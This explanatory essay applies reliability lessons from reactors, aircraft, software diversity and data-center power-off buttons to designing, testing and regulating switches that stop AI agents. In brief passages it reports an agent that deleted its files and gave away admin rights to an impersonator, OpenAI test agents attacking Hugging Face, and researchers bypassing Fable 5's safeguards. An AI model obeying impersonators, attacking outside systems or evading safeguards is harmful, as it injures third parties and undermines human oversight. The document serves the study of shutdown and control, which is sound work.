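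Under the guidance, manufacturers should also look for common causes of failure. Analysts check what else is in the same part of the airplane, what a burst tire or an engine fragment could hit, and whether supposedly independent parts share a design, a production error or a maintenance mistake.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer can get around such a rule without appearing to break it. The MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On October 29, 2018, a replacement sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS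 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157.

Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major," two categories below catastrophic. A failure rated major is allowed to result from a single fault. The rating depended on pilots recognizing and counteracting the problem within seconds. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticized that assumption because Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off, which the crews had faced at the same time as MCAS.

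Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor it used. The crew of Flight 302 used them, but this did not reverse the trim changes MCAS had already made. By then the airplane was so fast and so far out of trim that the crew could not turn the backup wheel by hand.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates MCAS only once for each high reading and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The comparison protects against one bad sensor but not against both reading wrong together, for example because ice has frozen them at the same angle. The limit on repeated activation still helps in that case.

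The imagined company could make the same mistake with its login service. Its engineers might rate a failure of the service as minor because someone can always call a technician at each site. That rating is correct only if the technician answers, has a key and finds the right breaker while the agents are deleting files and everyone else is calling too.

The 2024 revision also covers latent (hidden) faults, which matter more for an emergency stop than for most equipment. If a catastrophic condition requires two failures, and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further redundancy is impractical, that the second failure is unlikely, and that the hidden faults have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000. By analogy, a dead stop channel is the hidden failure that becomes catastrophic when agents run away. A single channel with one hidden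 fault per million hours would meet the limit if staff tested it monthly, but not if they tested it yearly.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One proposed remedy for shared bugs is to have separate teams each write their own program for the same job, hoping they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple missile defense program that had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

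The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those tests, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, only about 125 tests would have had more than one failure. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99 percent confidence.

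Some programmers made equivalent mistakes. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic, the two methods give the same result, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the answers sometimes differed. Other programmers made different mistakes that happened to cause errors on the same difficult inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this could happen even if programmers never spoke to each other. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Over all inputs, one program fails with probability E(θ), the average of θ. Two separately written programs fail together with probability

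E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on them, and no program fails on anything else. One program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs and two fail together on 0.25 percent, 100 times as often as independence would predict.

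Algirdas Avižienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of separately written versions, and his colleagues objected that serious projects use a stricter development process than the students did, with clearer rules for correcting the specification and more thorough testing. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and that anyone relying on that assumption needed evidence. Their answer is sound, but the objection still matters for anyone using the students' failure rates to predict those of an industrial project.

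The experiment also supports diversity more than its reputation suggests. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. A stop system that needs only one of two such programs to work would therefore fail about 54 times less often than a system with one program. If the programs had failed independently, it would fail about 1,900 times less often. Les Hatton argued in 1997, partly from this experiment, that several ordinary versions could be a better investment than one program written with great care.

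A pair of stop programs would probably do worse than these numbers suggest, because the students worked from a correct specification and their programs were compared with a reliable reference. If the imagined company's specification is "end every model process at the three sites" and omits the agents on customers' laptops, two teams can implement it perfectly and leave the same agents running. The IAEA noted that engineers still disagree about how to demonstrate that a computer-based safety system has no common-cause failures, a problem that a hand-operated breaker mostly avoids.

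### Two stop paths for one AI service

Suppose the company has built two ways to stop its agents. The first sends a command through its control plane to end the model's processes. The second closes the gateway that carries all the agents' requests. Different teams wrote them in different programming languages, and the diagram shows no connection between them. But engineers log in to both through the same service, and their control programs run at the same outside cloud provider and use the same open-source library to check security certificates.

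A login service shared by two shutdown paths can cancel most of the benefit of keeping them otherwise separate. Suppose each path fails on 1 percent of demands for reasons of its own, and the login service is down 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year. If each path had its own login service, both would fail on about 0.012 percent of demands. With one shared service, both fail on about 0.11 percent, nine times as often, and the login service accounts for about nine-tenths of those failures. Improving the paths themselves can't bring the figure below 0.1 percent.

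Even this assumes that login failures and emergencies are unrelated. A faulty update to the library could break the agents' access rules and the certificate check in both stop programs at once, so the company would lose its stop paths when it needed them.

Certificates can fail simultaneously without any update. On December 6, 2018, an expired certificate in software from Ericsson, a supplier of telephone network equipment, cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. The certificate expired at the same moment on every piece of equipment that used it, so a spare running the same software would not have helped. If an AI company issued the certificates for both of its stop paths on the same day, both could expire together.

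| What the paths share | How both can fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | An outage locks engineers out of both | Let one path check an emergency key by itself |
| Cloud provider | A fault in a worldwide service stops both control programs, even in different regions | Run one on the company's own hardware |
| Software library | The same bad update reaches both | Update one path first and test it before updating the other |
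| Certificates | Both expire or lose their validity together | Use different issuers and expiry dates |
| Control voltage | One surge disables both trip supplies | Give the breakers an undervoltage device as well as a shunt trip |
| Maintenance | One technician repeats the same mistake | Service the channels on different days and test the first before touching the second |
| Specification | Both programs omit the same machines | Have someone outside the two teams list what must stop |

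Each separation has a drawback. An emergency key is another secret to protect. Delaying an update on one path may leave a known security hole open there for longer. The company can accept some sharing between paths if it has a third path that doesn't depend on what they share, such as technicians who can open the breakers by hand.

Engineers can find the shared parts by listing everything each path needs, including indirect dependencies, and comparing the lists. At Forsmark, an engineer who traced the diesel generator's speed controls back to their power supply would have found the UPS. But lists made from diagrams repeat any mistakes in the diagrams. A more convincing check is to switch off the login service on a quiet day and try to stop a test model by both paths.

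### How far reactors and aircraft are a guide

The hardware lessons apply almost directly to data centers. A data center's main breakers can have the same two kinds of trip device as Salem's, and their latches wear and dry out in much the same way. A UPS can pass on a surge or shut down because of one in a data center just as it can in a nuclear plant. The organizational lessons also apply, since any company can leave a breaker off its equipment list or assume that a shutdown worked as designed because it eventually worked.

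These failure rates don't transfer to AI shutdown systems. The NRC's estimate of a 19 percent chance that a second breaker fails after the first comes from a model of reactor equipment, and aviation's one-in-a-billion target applies to conditions that manufacturers spend years analyzing part by part. An AI company has no comparable evidence for software that changes every week.

Servers need only brief cooling after a shutdown, so they are easier to make safe than reactors or airplanes. The company can therefore use de-energize-to-trip designs, which shut down when power is lost, more freely than Forsmark could. But its AI is harder to stop than Salem's reactor, which was in one building and would stop if either of two breakers opened. The company has to stop every copy of the AI at three sites, and every agent acting elsewhere.

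Software can also fail and be repaired much faster than hardware. Worn latches failed at one reactor while others kept working, but a bad update can disable every stop program in the world within seconds, and a corrected update can repair them almost as fast. By contrast, Oskarshamn 1, another Swedish reactor with electrical supplies like Forsmark's, stayed shut from early August 2006 until January 20, 2007 while engineers rebuilt those supplies.

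Three days after the Forsmark event, Sweden's regulator asked every licensee whether its reactors could withstand the same disturbance, which led owners to shut some of them down, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Researchers similarly report and catalog security holes in software so that other users can fix them. But a stop command that silently fails may not count as a security hole, and a company that discovers such a failure has much less reason to tell its competitors.

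## Unwanted shutdowns and the harm that stopping can do

A stop button that works every time can still do more harm than good if it also stops the servers when nothing is wrong. Suppose the imagined company adds a second stop channel in Dublin, so that either one can shut the site down. With the failure rates assumed earlier and a β of 10 percent, needless stops rise from about one every 11 years to one every 6. If a real emergency comes once a decade, the second channel prevents about one failed shutdown every 2,500 years. The company gets roughly 200 extra needless stops for every failed shutdown it prevents, so the second channel is worth adding only if a failed shutdown does more than 200 times as much harm as a needless stop.

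### The New York subway, August 29, 2021

An emergency power off (EPO) button stopped half of New York's subway on the evening of August 29, 2021. At 8:25 p.m., power to the subway's control center dipped for a few milliseconds, too briefly to explain the later outage, Bloomberg reports. At 9:06, everything connected to one of the center's power distribution units lost power because someone had pressed its EPO button, according to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*. The outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains. Many climbed down onto the tracks, Newsday reports, and service stayed suspended while crews searched the tunnels for them.

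Staff reset the breakers at 10:30, 84 minutes after the button press. Resetting a breaker takes moments, so they probably spent most of that time working out what had happened. HDR, one of two engineering firms that investigated for the state, blamed the delay on poorly organized maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring power distribution.

The button had no protective cover, and still had none when the other firm, WSP, came to investigate, according to findings quoted in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (Donelan, 2021). The transit authority promised to install a monitoring system, reorganize maintenance and add cables to supply the equipment by another route. These measures make an accidental press less damaging, which is sensible because no cover prevents every mistake. But the extra cables also weaken the button, because equipment that can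 draw power from a second distribution unit keeps running when someone presses the button on the first.

### How often it happens

Data center staff and visitors have pressed emergency power off (EPO) buttons by mistake for decades. Miller (2007), in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*, reports that one maker of uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) counted 20 EPO incidents in 18 months, or 13 percent of all its UPS failures. Another maker attributed 26 percent of failures caused by human error to the button. At a financial institution managing $3 trillion, a delivery person who wanted to open a door pressed the red EPO button instead of a gray one. Huff, in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, recalls an operator who stood in front of a mainframe to protect it from visiting schoolchildren, then leaned back onto its EPO button.

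The first maker's figures are from 2002 and 2003, so they are weak evidence of today's rate. Since 2011 the US electrical code has let operators put the button outside the computer room, according to IEEE (2017), though many older installations remain.

A false alarm can also cause an unwanted shutdown without anyone pressing a button. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, the fire standard NFPA 75 requires operators to disconnect electronic equipment when a gas extinguishing system discharges, unless a risk assessment justifies leaving it on. Some building codes also require smoke detectors to shut down large air handlers, so a faulty detector could stop the cooling while the servers keep running.

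### Safeguards that can block a real stop

Richard Sawyer, a data center consultant quoted by Miller, recommended putting the button under a cover with an alarm and requiring several deliberate steps to use it. He also suggested separate buttons for the distribution units, the air conditioning and the UPS feed. Each of these changes prevents some accidental shutdowns but makes some intended ones more likely to fail.

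| Change | Accident it prevents | How a real stop can then fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-up cover | Someone leans on the button | The cover jams, or staff have fitted the wrong kind |
| Alarm on the cover | Someone mistakes the button for a door release | A person hears the alarm and assumes the power is off |
| Key and button together | One careless press | The key is missing, or either switch is broken |
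| Ten-second delay with a cancel button | A press that someone notices at once | Fire damages the circuit during the delay, or someone cancels a genuine stop |
| Separate buttons for power and cooling | One press that stops everything | Someone presses only the cooling button, and the servers overheat |
| Battery inside the computer | Data loss when someone presses the room's button | The computer keeps running on its battery |

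The wrong kind of cover on a shutdown button is a hazard. Finch (2021), in *Famous operational issues*, explains that some covers keep people from pressing the button, while others lock it down after a press so that nobody can restore power too soon. His workplace bought a cover after several accidental presses, and staff discovered it was the locking kind when a colleague demonstrated it.

IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes a computer whose internal battery keeps it running after someone cuts the room's power, unless an installer has connected a cable between the room's emergency power-off system and the computer's own. With the cable connected, pressing the room's emergency button also shuts down the computer, which loses everything in its memory.

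Written rules can also delay a shutdown. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* tells anyone who sees a danger in the server room to contact staff in the hallway first and to press the button only if none are available. Asking staff first is reasonable for an odd smell, but it is slow if someone is being electrocuted.

For the imagined company's runaway agents, a short delay before shutdown would guard against mistaken presses and do little harm. At 1,000 deletions a minute, the agents would delete about 170 of customers' files in ten seconds, while a mistaken press would interrupt every customer at the site. In a fire, the same ten seconds could matter much more, so the company might put the delay on the engineers' control but not on the firefighters' button.

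### Three kinds of stop

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

If an operator cuts the power to a heavy factory roller, it may spin for minutes, whereas a motor that still has power can brake it in seconds. For an emergency stop, the standard allows only category 0, which cuts power immediately, and category 1, which cuts it after the machine has stopped. A sudden loss of power can itself be hazardous. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* notes that the US electrical code requires an orderly shutdown for some industrial processes, and that such shutdowns are common in nuclear plants and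 paper mills.

The standard's categories were written for machinery with moving parts, but they also suit an AI cluster well. Opening the UPS output and bypass breakers is a category 0 stop, and it erases whatever the servers hold in memory. If the company is training a new model on 10,000 chips and saves its progress every hour, an abrupt stop loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. The damage to databases can be worse. *Controls POR*, the outage procedure at the US physics laboratory Fermilab, calls for a database expert as soon as possible, because databases that lose power before a proper shutdown may become corrupted. An abrupt stop may also erase the evidence of what the agents were doing.

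A category 1 stop saves the work before cutting the power, but it relies on the software being stopped. The faulty update that made the agents delete files may also have broken the routine that saves their records, or a server may freeze halfway through. The company therefore needs a timer that starts with the stop signal and cuts the power when it runs out, whether or not the software has finished. Some industrial motor drives work this way. The timer should be outside the servers, and the software must not be able to extend it.

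Suppose saving usually takes 40 seconds and occasionally 70, so the company sets the timer to 90. At noon an engineer gives the stop command, which first closes the agents' gateway and then tells every server to save. Most finish by 12:00:40. At 12:01:30 the breakers open and cut power to every server, including any that have frozen. If the command had left the gateway open, the agents could have deleted another 1,500 files in those 90 seconds. A 30-second timer would interrupt nearly every save, so the company would have the delay of a category 1 stop and still lose data as in a category 0 stop.

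The software should keep the previous saved copy until the new one is complete, because the timer may interrupt the save. The saved list of tasks will include the deletions, so a restart must not resume those tasks automatically.

Category 2 corresponds to ending the model's processes and leaving the servers on. Investigators can then examine the machines, and staff can recover quickly from a false alarm. But one command can restart the model, so Category 2 works best as a first response while someone decides whether to cut the power.

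Operators sometimes choose a controlled stop to avoid an abrupt one. When high winds and fire danger threatened the electricity supply to a US energy laboratory, staff shut its computers down in advance, according to NREL's *Recent Outages* (2024). They accepted that they would lose computing time to avoid a possible power loss in the middle of a job.

### What happens to the grid

A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency. The initial rate of increase is

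fΔP/(2E)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost demand, and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines.

Suppose a small island grid runs at 50 hertz and its machines store 25,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. If a 30-megawatt (MW) data center stops, the frequency starts to rise by 0.03 hertz a second, which generator controls can easily correct. If 500 MW of data centers stop together, it starts to rise by 0.5 hertz a second. If the frequency climbs too far before the controls respond, protective equipment disconnects generators. If it disconnects too many, the grid goes from a surplus of power to a shortage.

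The eastern US grid has far more spinning machinery, so the same loss would hardly change its frequency. Local voltage is the more likely problem there, as it was in Virginia in July 2024. Equipment that supports the voltage under heavy demand stays connected when that demand disappears, so the voltage rises.

A software stop can have the same effect on the grid as opening a breaker, because a busy AI chip draws several times as much power as an idle one. A command that ends every model process within seconds removes much of a site's demand, even though the building still has electricity. If a government stopped 500 MW of AI in ten groups of 50 MW, 30 seconds apart, the last group would run four and a half minutes longer than the first.

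Operators can avoid most of the harm from that wait. They can cut the agents off from the outside world everywhere at once, then give the idle chips meaningless calculations and reduce that work in steps. Engineers already use this filler work to smooth the power swings of large training runs. However, it adds another program that has to work during an emergency, so the final power cut should not depend on it.

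### Customers who depend on the model

A hospital that uses the imagined company's model to draft letters can go back to typing them if the model shuts down. If it uses the model to decide which scans a doctor should read first, an urgent scan may wait in the queue until someone notices that the sorting has stopped. A bank that screens card payments with the model must either approve payments unchecked or refuse them, and it needs to decide which before the model shuts down. If an agent is stopped halfway through a firm's payroll, the firm has to find out who has been paid.

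The closest large-scale precedent came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed procedures, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Those computers ran whole organizations, so losing a model would usually do less damage. But it would still affect every customer at once, making it hard for them to help one another.

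Customers can keep working during a shutdown if they have a fallback, such as an older model, another company's model, a set of fixed rules, or people. The fallback has to survive the shutdown. If the company's older model runs on the same servers as the faulty one, cutting power to those servers stops both. A competitor may not have enough chips if all the customers switch to its model. If the fallback can handle only 300,000 of the million requests customers normally send each hour, the company has to decide in advance whose requests go first, and hospitals would be an obvious choice.

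An automatic fallback can also defeat the shutdown if it passes every unfinished task to the older model, which may then carry on with the deletions. The company should transfer only customers' essential questions to that model and leave the agents' task queue frozen.

Graduated measures may avoid the need for a full stop. The company could withdraw the agents' permission to delete files, restrict them to reading, or refuse new tasks while it investigates. Withdrawing delete permission would have ended the harm in this case and left the rest of the service running. But to choose a measure, the engineers must know what the agents are doing wrong, and they may lose minutes arguing over which one is enough. Setting a deadline helps. If the deletions have not stopped within two minutes, the engineers shut down everything.

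AI developers already use graduated measures for individual requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched with filters that passed questions on topics such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026).

### The export-control order of June 2026

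Those filters did not prevent a much broader stop. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew them from everyone after a US government order on June 12. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not demand a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

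Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. A selective stop would have required Anthropic to check users' nationality beforehand. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says developers should now evaluate whether they need such controls. Such checks would be intrusive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and harder to apply where people reach the model through another company's product.

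The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that its older, less capable models could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. It also says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders have heard mainly Anthropic's side. David Sacks, a White House adviser quoted by InfoQ (2026), wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

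The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so customers regained access to the model but now have more individual requests stopped unnecessarily.

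The order probably did less damage because customers had used the models for only three days and Opus 4.8 remained available. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would do far more harm.

### The switch as a target

On April 15, 2007, a disgruntled technician pressed the emergency power-off (EPO) button at the data center that controlled California's electricity grid. The FBI called it deliberate sabotage, according to Miller, and officials said it could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday night. A cover over the button does little to stop someone who means to press it. An attacker who gained control of a remote switch for AI chips might shut down thousands of buildings rather than one.

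In August 2025, Nvidia's Reber argued against built-in kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. He meant that one flaw could bring down the service, not that one failed part could prevent a shutdown. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, and US officials were considering requirements of their own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

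Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while still allowing officials to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. He also rejects a comparison with remote wipe on smartphones, because the phone's owner chooses and controls it. A hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that the user could not remove.

Supporters of hardware controls say they are not proposing secret access. The Center for a New American Security argued in 2024 that its operating licenses would not require hidden monitoring of users or insecure back doors. Its proposal also covers specialized data center chips, so Reber's examples of medical scanners and game consoles mostly don't apply to it.

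The risk also depends on the design of the switch. If chips obey a signed "stop" command, a thief with the signing key can halt all of them within seconds. If they run on expiring licenses, the stolen key only lets the thief keep chips running. To stop them, an attacker has to block new licenses until the old ones expire, which gives the operators time to respond. Reber's objection is therefore strongest against remote commands, but it still has some force against licenses. A flaw in the circuit that checks licenses could be impossible to repair after the chip leaves the factory, and a long attack on the licensing authority could stop every chip that depends on it.

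Nvidia also sells these chips abroad and would lose business if foreign customers feared an American-controlled switch. This is a reason to read its claims carefully, but the technical risk would be the same whoever described it.

The imagined company can avoid outside control by keeping its stop key to itself. Anyone who stole the key could still shut down all three sites. Requiring two keys held by different people would make that much harder, but then losing either key would block a genuine stop.

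## Deciding to stop, testing the switch, and what proposed laws require

If a stop command requires keys held by two people, both must be reachable for it to work. A director who alone may order a shutdown is a single point of failure, like the login service in Ohio.

### Who may order a stop

Suppose only the imagined company's operations director has the authority to stop the agents everywhere, and colleagues can reach her within ten minutes 95 percent of the time. In one emergency out of 20, nobody with that authority can be reached in time. If the rules also require consent from the heads of legal affairs and customer service, and each is as easy to reach as she is, all three can be reached in time only 86 percent of the time. If any one of the three is allowed to act alone, nobody can be reached in time in about one emergency out of 8,000.

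That last figure holds only if the three are unreachable for unrelated reasons, but they might all be on the same flight to a company retreat. An on-call team has a similar weakness if one paging app alerts all five of its members. The company could also page people through a second service and give someone in Osaka the same authority, since it is afternoon there when people in Ohio are asleep.

It helps to separate the authority to stop from the authority to restart. The on-call engineer could stop the agents without asking anyone, while a restart would need two managers. A mistaken stop would interrupt some service, but a manager's absence couldn't prevent a necessary stop.

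California adopted a similar division for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. As Perez explains, employers there must let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Federal law gives the employee closest to the hazard only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. At the imagined company, the first person to learn of the deletions may be a customer service worker on the phone. She needs a direct line to someone with the power to stop the agents, even though she doesn't need that power herself.

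The company still has to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Why people with the authority may not use it

Airline pilots rarely abandon a bad landing, even though they have the authority to do so. When an approach is unstable, for example too fast or too high, the rules require the crew to climb away and try again. Crews do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most of the others presumably end in safe landings, so crews get used to ignoring the rule. The industry responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

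An engineer watching AI agents is in a worse position than a pilot approaching a runway in one respect, because she must stay alert for hours rather than minutes. People lose vigilance when they monitor a process that seldom needs them, and they tend to trust the machine even when it is wrong. She may also expect blame for a needless stop that interrupts every customer, whereas a delay is easier to defend as caution. The company can reduce that pressure by promising in writing not to punish anyone who stops the agents in good faith.

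It can also set the trigger in advance. A rule might suspend the agents if deletions stay above 200 a minute for two minutes and nobody has explained why. A preset trigger is particularly useful when an agent goes wrong gradually, through steps that each look reasonable. In one experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that gives about seven seconds' warning, which is enough for an automatic rule but not for a phone call.

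### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

A company can have a working switch and people ready to use it without knowing that its own system is the one to stop. From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defenses, without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, a week after it ended.

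During those three days, Hugging Face had no reason to call OpenAI, and no official could have known which company should receive a stop order. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know it needed to. Even a switch that worked within one second would not have affected the attack, because nothing prompted OpenAI to use it.

Faster tracing might have supplied that link. If agents' requests carried an identifier that led back to the operator, a victim could report the identifier to a telephone line the operator staffs at all hours. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. That would help an investigation, but during a three-day attack the evidence has to reach the operator within hours.

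### Full and partial proof tests

A full proof test starts with a simulated sign of trouble and ends when someone has confirmed that the servers have lost power. A partial test covers only some of the steps in that sequence. Refineries, for example, commonly test a shutdown valve by closing it slightly and reopening it, which shows that the valve can move but doesn't show that it can shut tightly.

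A data center's spare power path allows a more thorough partial test. If path B can carry the whole load, technicians can press the stop button for path A and let its breakers open fully, and the servers should keep running through their second cords. They can test path B the following week. Any server with a faulty second cord will lose power during the test, so the company should expect a few to shut down.

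No combination of such tests shows that both paths will open together. To test that, the company has to switch off servers, which it can do one hall at a time. Suppose the Ohio site has six halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. Every two months, staff move customers' work out of one hall and then cut all its power. Each hall then gets one full test a year, and the site's shared controller is tested six times a year.

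| Test | What it exercises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Call-out drill | The alert, the on-call staff and the decision | Every device that acts after the decision |
| Stopping a harmless test model at all three sites | Logins, the control plane, automatic restart and failover | The breakers, and agents with customers' credentials |
| Opening path A while the servers run on path B | The button, wiring, trip devices and breakers of path A | Whether both paths open together |
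| Cutting all power to one hall | Every link within that hall | A signal to all six halls at once |
| Stopping a whole site | Every link at that site | The other two sites |

Partial tests have to overlap. If one technician tests from the button to the relay's coil and another tests from the relay's contacts to the breaker, nobody has tested whether the coil moves the contacts. Staff should also test the equipment in the condition they find it. If a technician oils a stiff breaker before the yearly test, the test won't show whether the breaker would have opened without the oil.

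Drills test the people, but staff can prepare for an announced drill in a way they couldn't for a real emergency. The company could hold an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. and tell the operations director not to answer her phone. Staff should record when the alert arrived, someone decided to stop the system, the command went out and a measurement confirmed the stop. If the drill takes 25 minutes and 20 of them pass before anyone decides, the company would waste money by buying a faster breaker.

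### The bypass that someone forgets to remove

To test a sensor or a button without stopping the servers, technicians often install a bypass, which keeps the breaker closed whatever the stop circuit does. A forgotten bypass disables the channel without any visible sign. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, two closed valves kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. Staff had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier.

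Suppose technicians forget to remove the bypass after one test in 100, and the next test reveals the mistake. The channel is then unavailable 1 percent of the time, more than twice the downtime that hidden faults cause in a single channel tested yearly. Testing more often reduces downtime from hidden faults but not from forgotten bypasses, because each test is another chance to leave the bypass in place.

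If each bypass cancels itself after four hours and the company tests monthly, the share of time lost to forgotten bypasses falls from 1 percent to about 0.005 percent. An alarm in the control room should stay on while any bypass is active, and a second person should check that the circuit is back to normal. The timer could also fail, so the company should include it in the test.

Software has bypasses as well. An engineer who wants to rehearse a stop without disturbing customers might set the Osaka scheduler to ignore stop commands for an hour. If she forgets to reverse the setting, a real command will stop the agents in Ohio and Dublin but not those in Osaka.

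### Confirming a stop from outside

A server's power draw is better evidence of a shutdown than the server's own report, because the report comes from the software the company is trying to shut down.

Suppose each of the 2,000 servers in Osaka draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 3 when idle. Ending the model's processes on all of them should lower the total from 20 megawatts to 6. If 50 servers keep working, the total is 6.35 megawatts, only 6 percent higher, and ordinary variation could hide the difference. In a single rack of four servers, one busy server raises the reading from 12 kilowatts to 19, which is easy to see. The company should therefore compare readings rack by rack.

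The meter's location also matters, because a meter on the utility line reads zero when the building is running on its generators. Low power does not prove that the model is no longer loaded, since an idle server may still hold it in memory, ready for the next request. If the company has cut the power to a rack, the test is simpler, because a meter downstream of any batteries should read zero.

For agents, the equivalent measurement comes from customers' file storage services, which keep their own logs of deletions. The company can arrange in advance to see a running count. If there were 1,000 deletions a minute before the stop and there are still 30 a minute ten minutes after it, some agents are still running.

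The company should record when each channel acted and treat any channel that did nothing as a failure, even if the servers went off. Otherwise it could overlook a dead channel, as Salem's staff did.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act asks of the switch

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the bill in the US Congress that deals most directly with AI shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

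Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities.

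If the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the department may order the company to use any of these capabilities. The company must carry out the order "as soon as practicable," preserve the model and its records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, remote measurements, an inspection or another forensic review. From an engineer's point of view, this outside verification is the bill's best feature.

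But verification comes only after an order. The bill sets no maximum probability of failure and no time limit in minutes, and it doesn't require a second channel or any test before an emergency. A company could comply even if its whole shutdown depended on one login service. The department could add such requirements in its rules. It would also have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI, but those would be voluntary.

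One clause weakens the incentive to test. It excuses a technical defect that puts a company in violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a company that tests every month and repairs what it finds, but the 30 days never begin for a company that doesn't discover its defects because it never tests.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must report covered incidents within 15 days. These include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A breaker that seized and failed to open would probably not qualify if someone then stopped the servers another way. Regulators would therefore not hear about the kind of near miss from which the nuclear industry learned most about its trip breakers. The reports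 would be exempt from public records laws.

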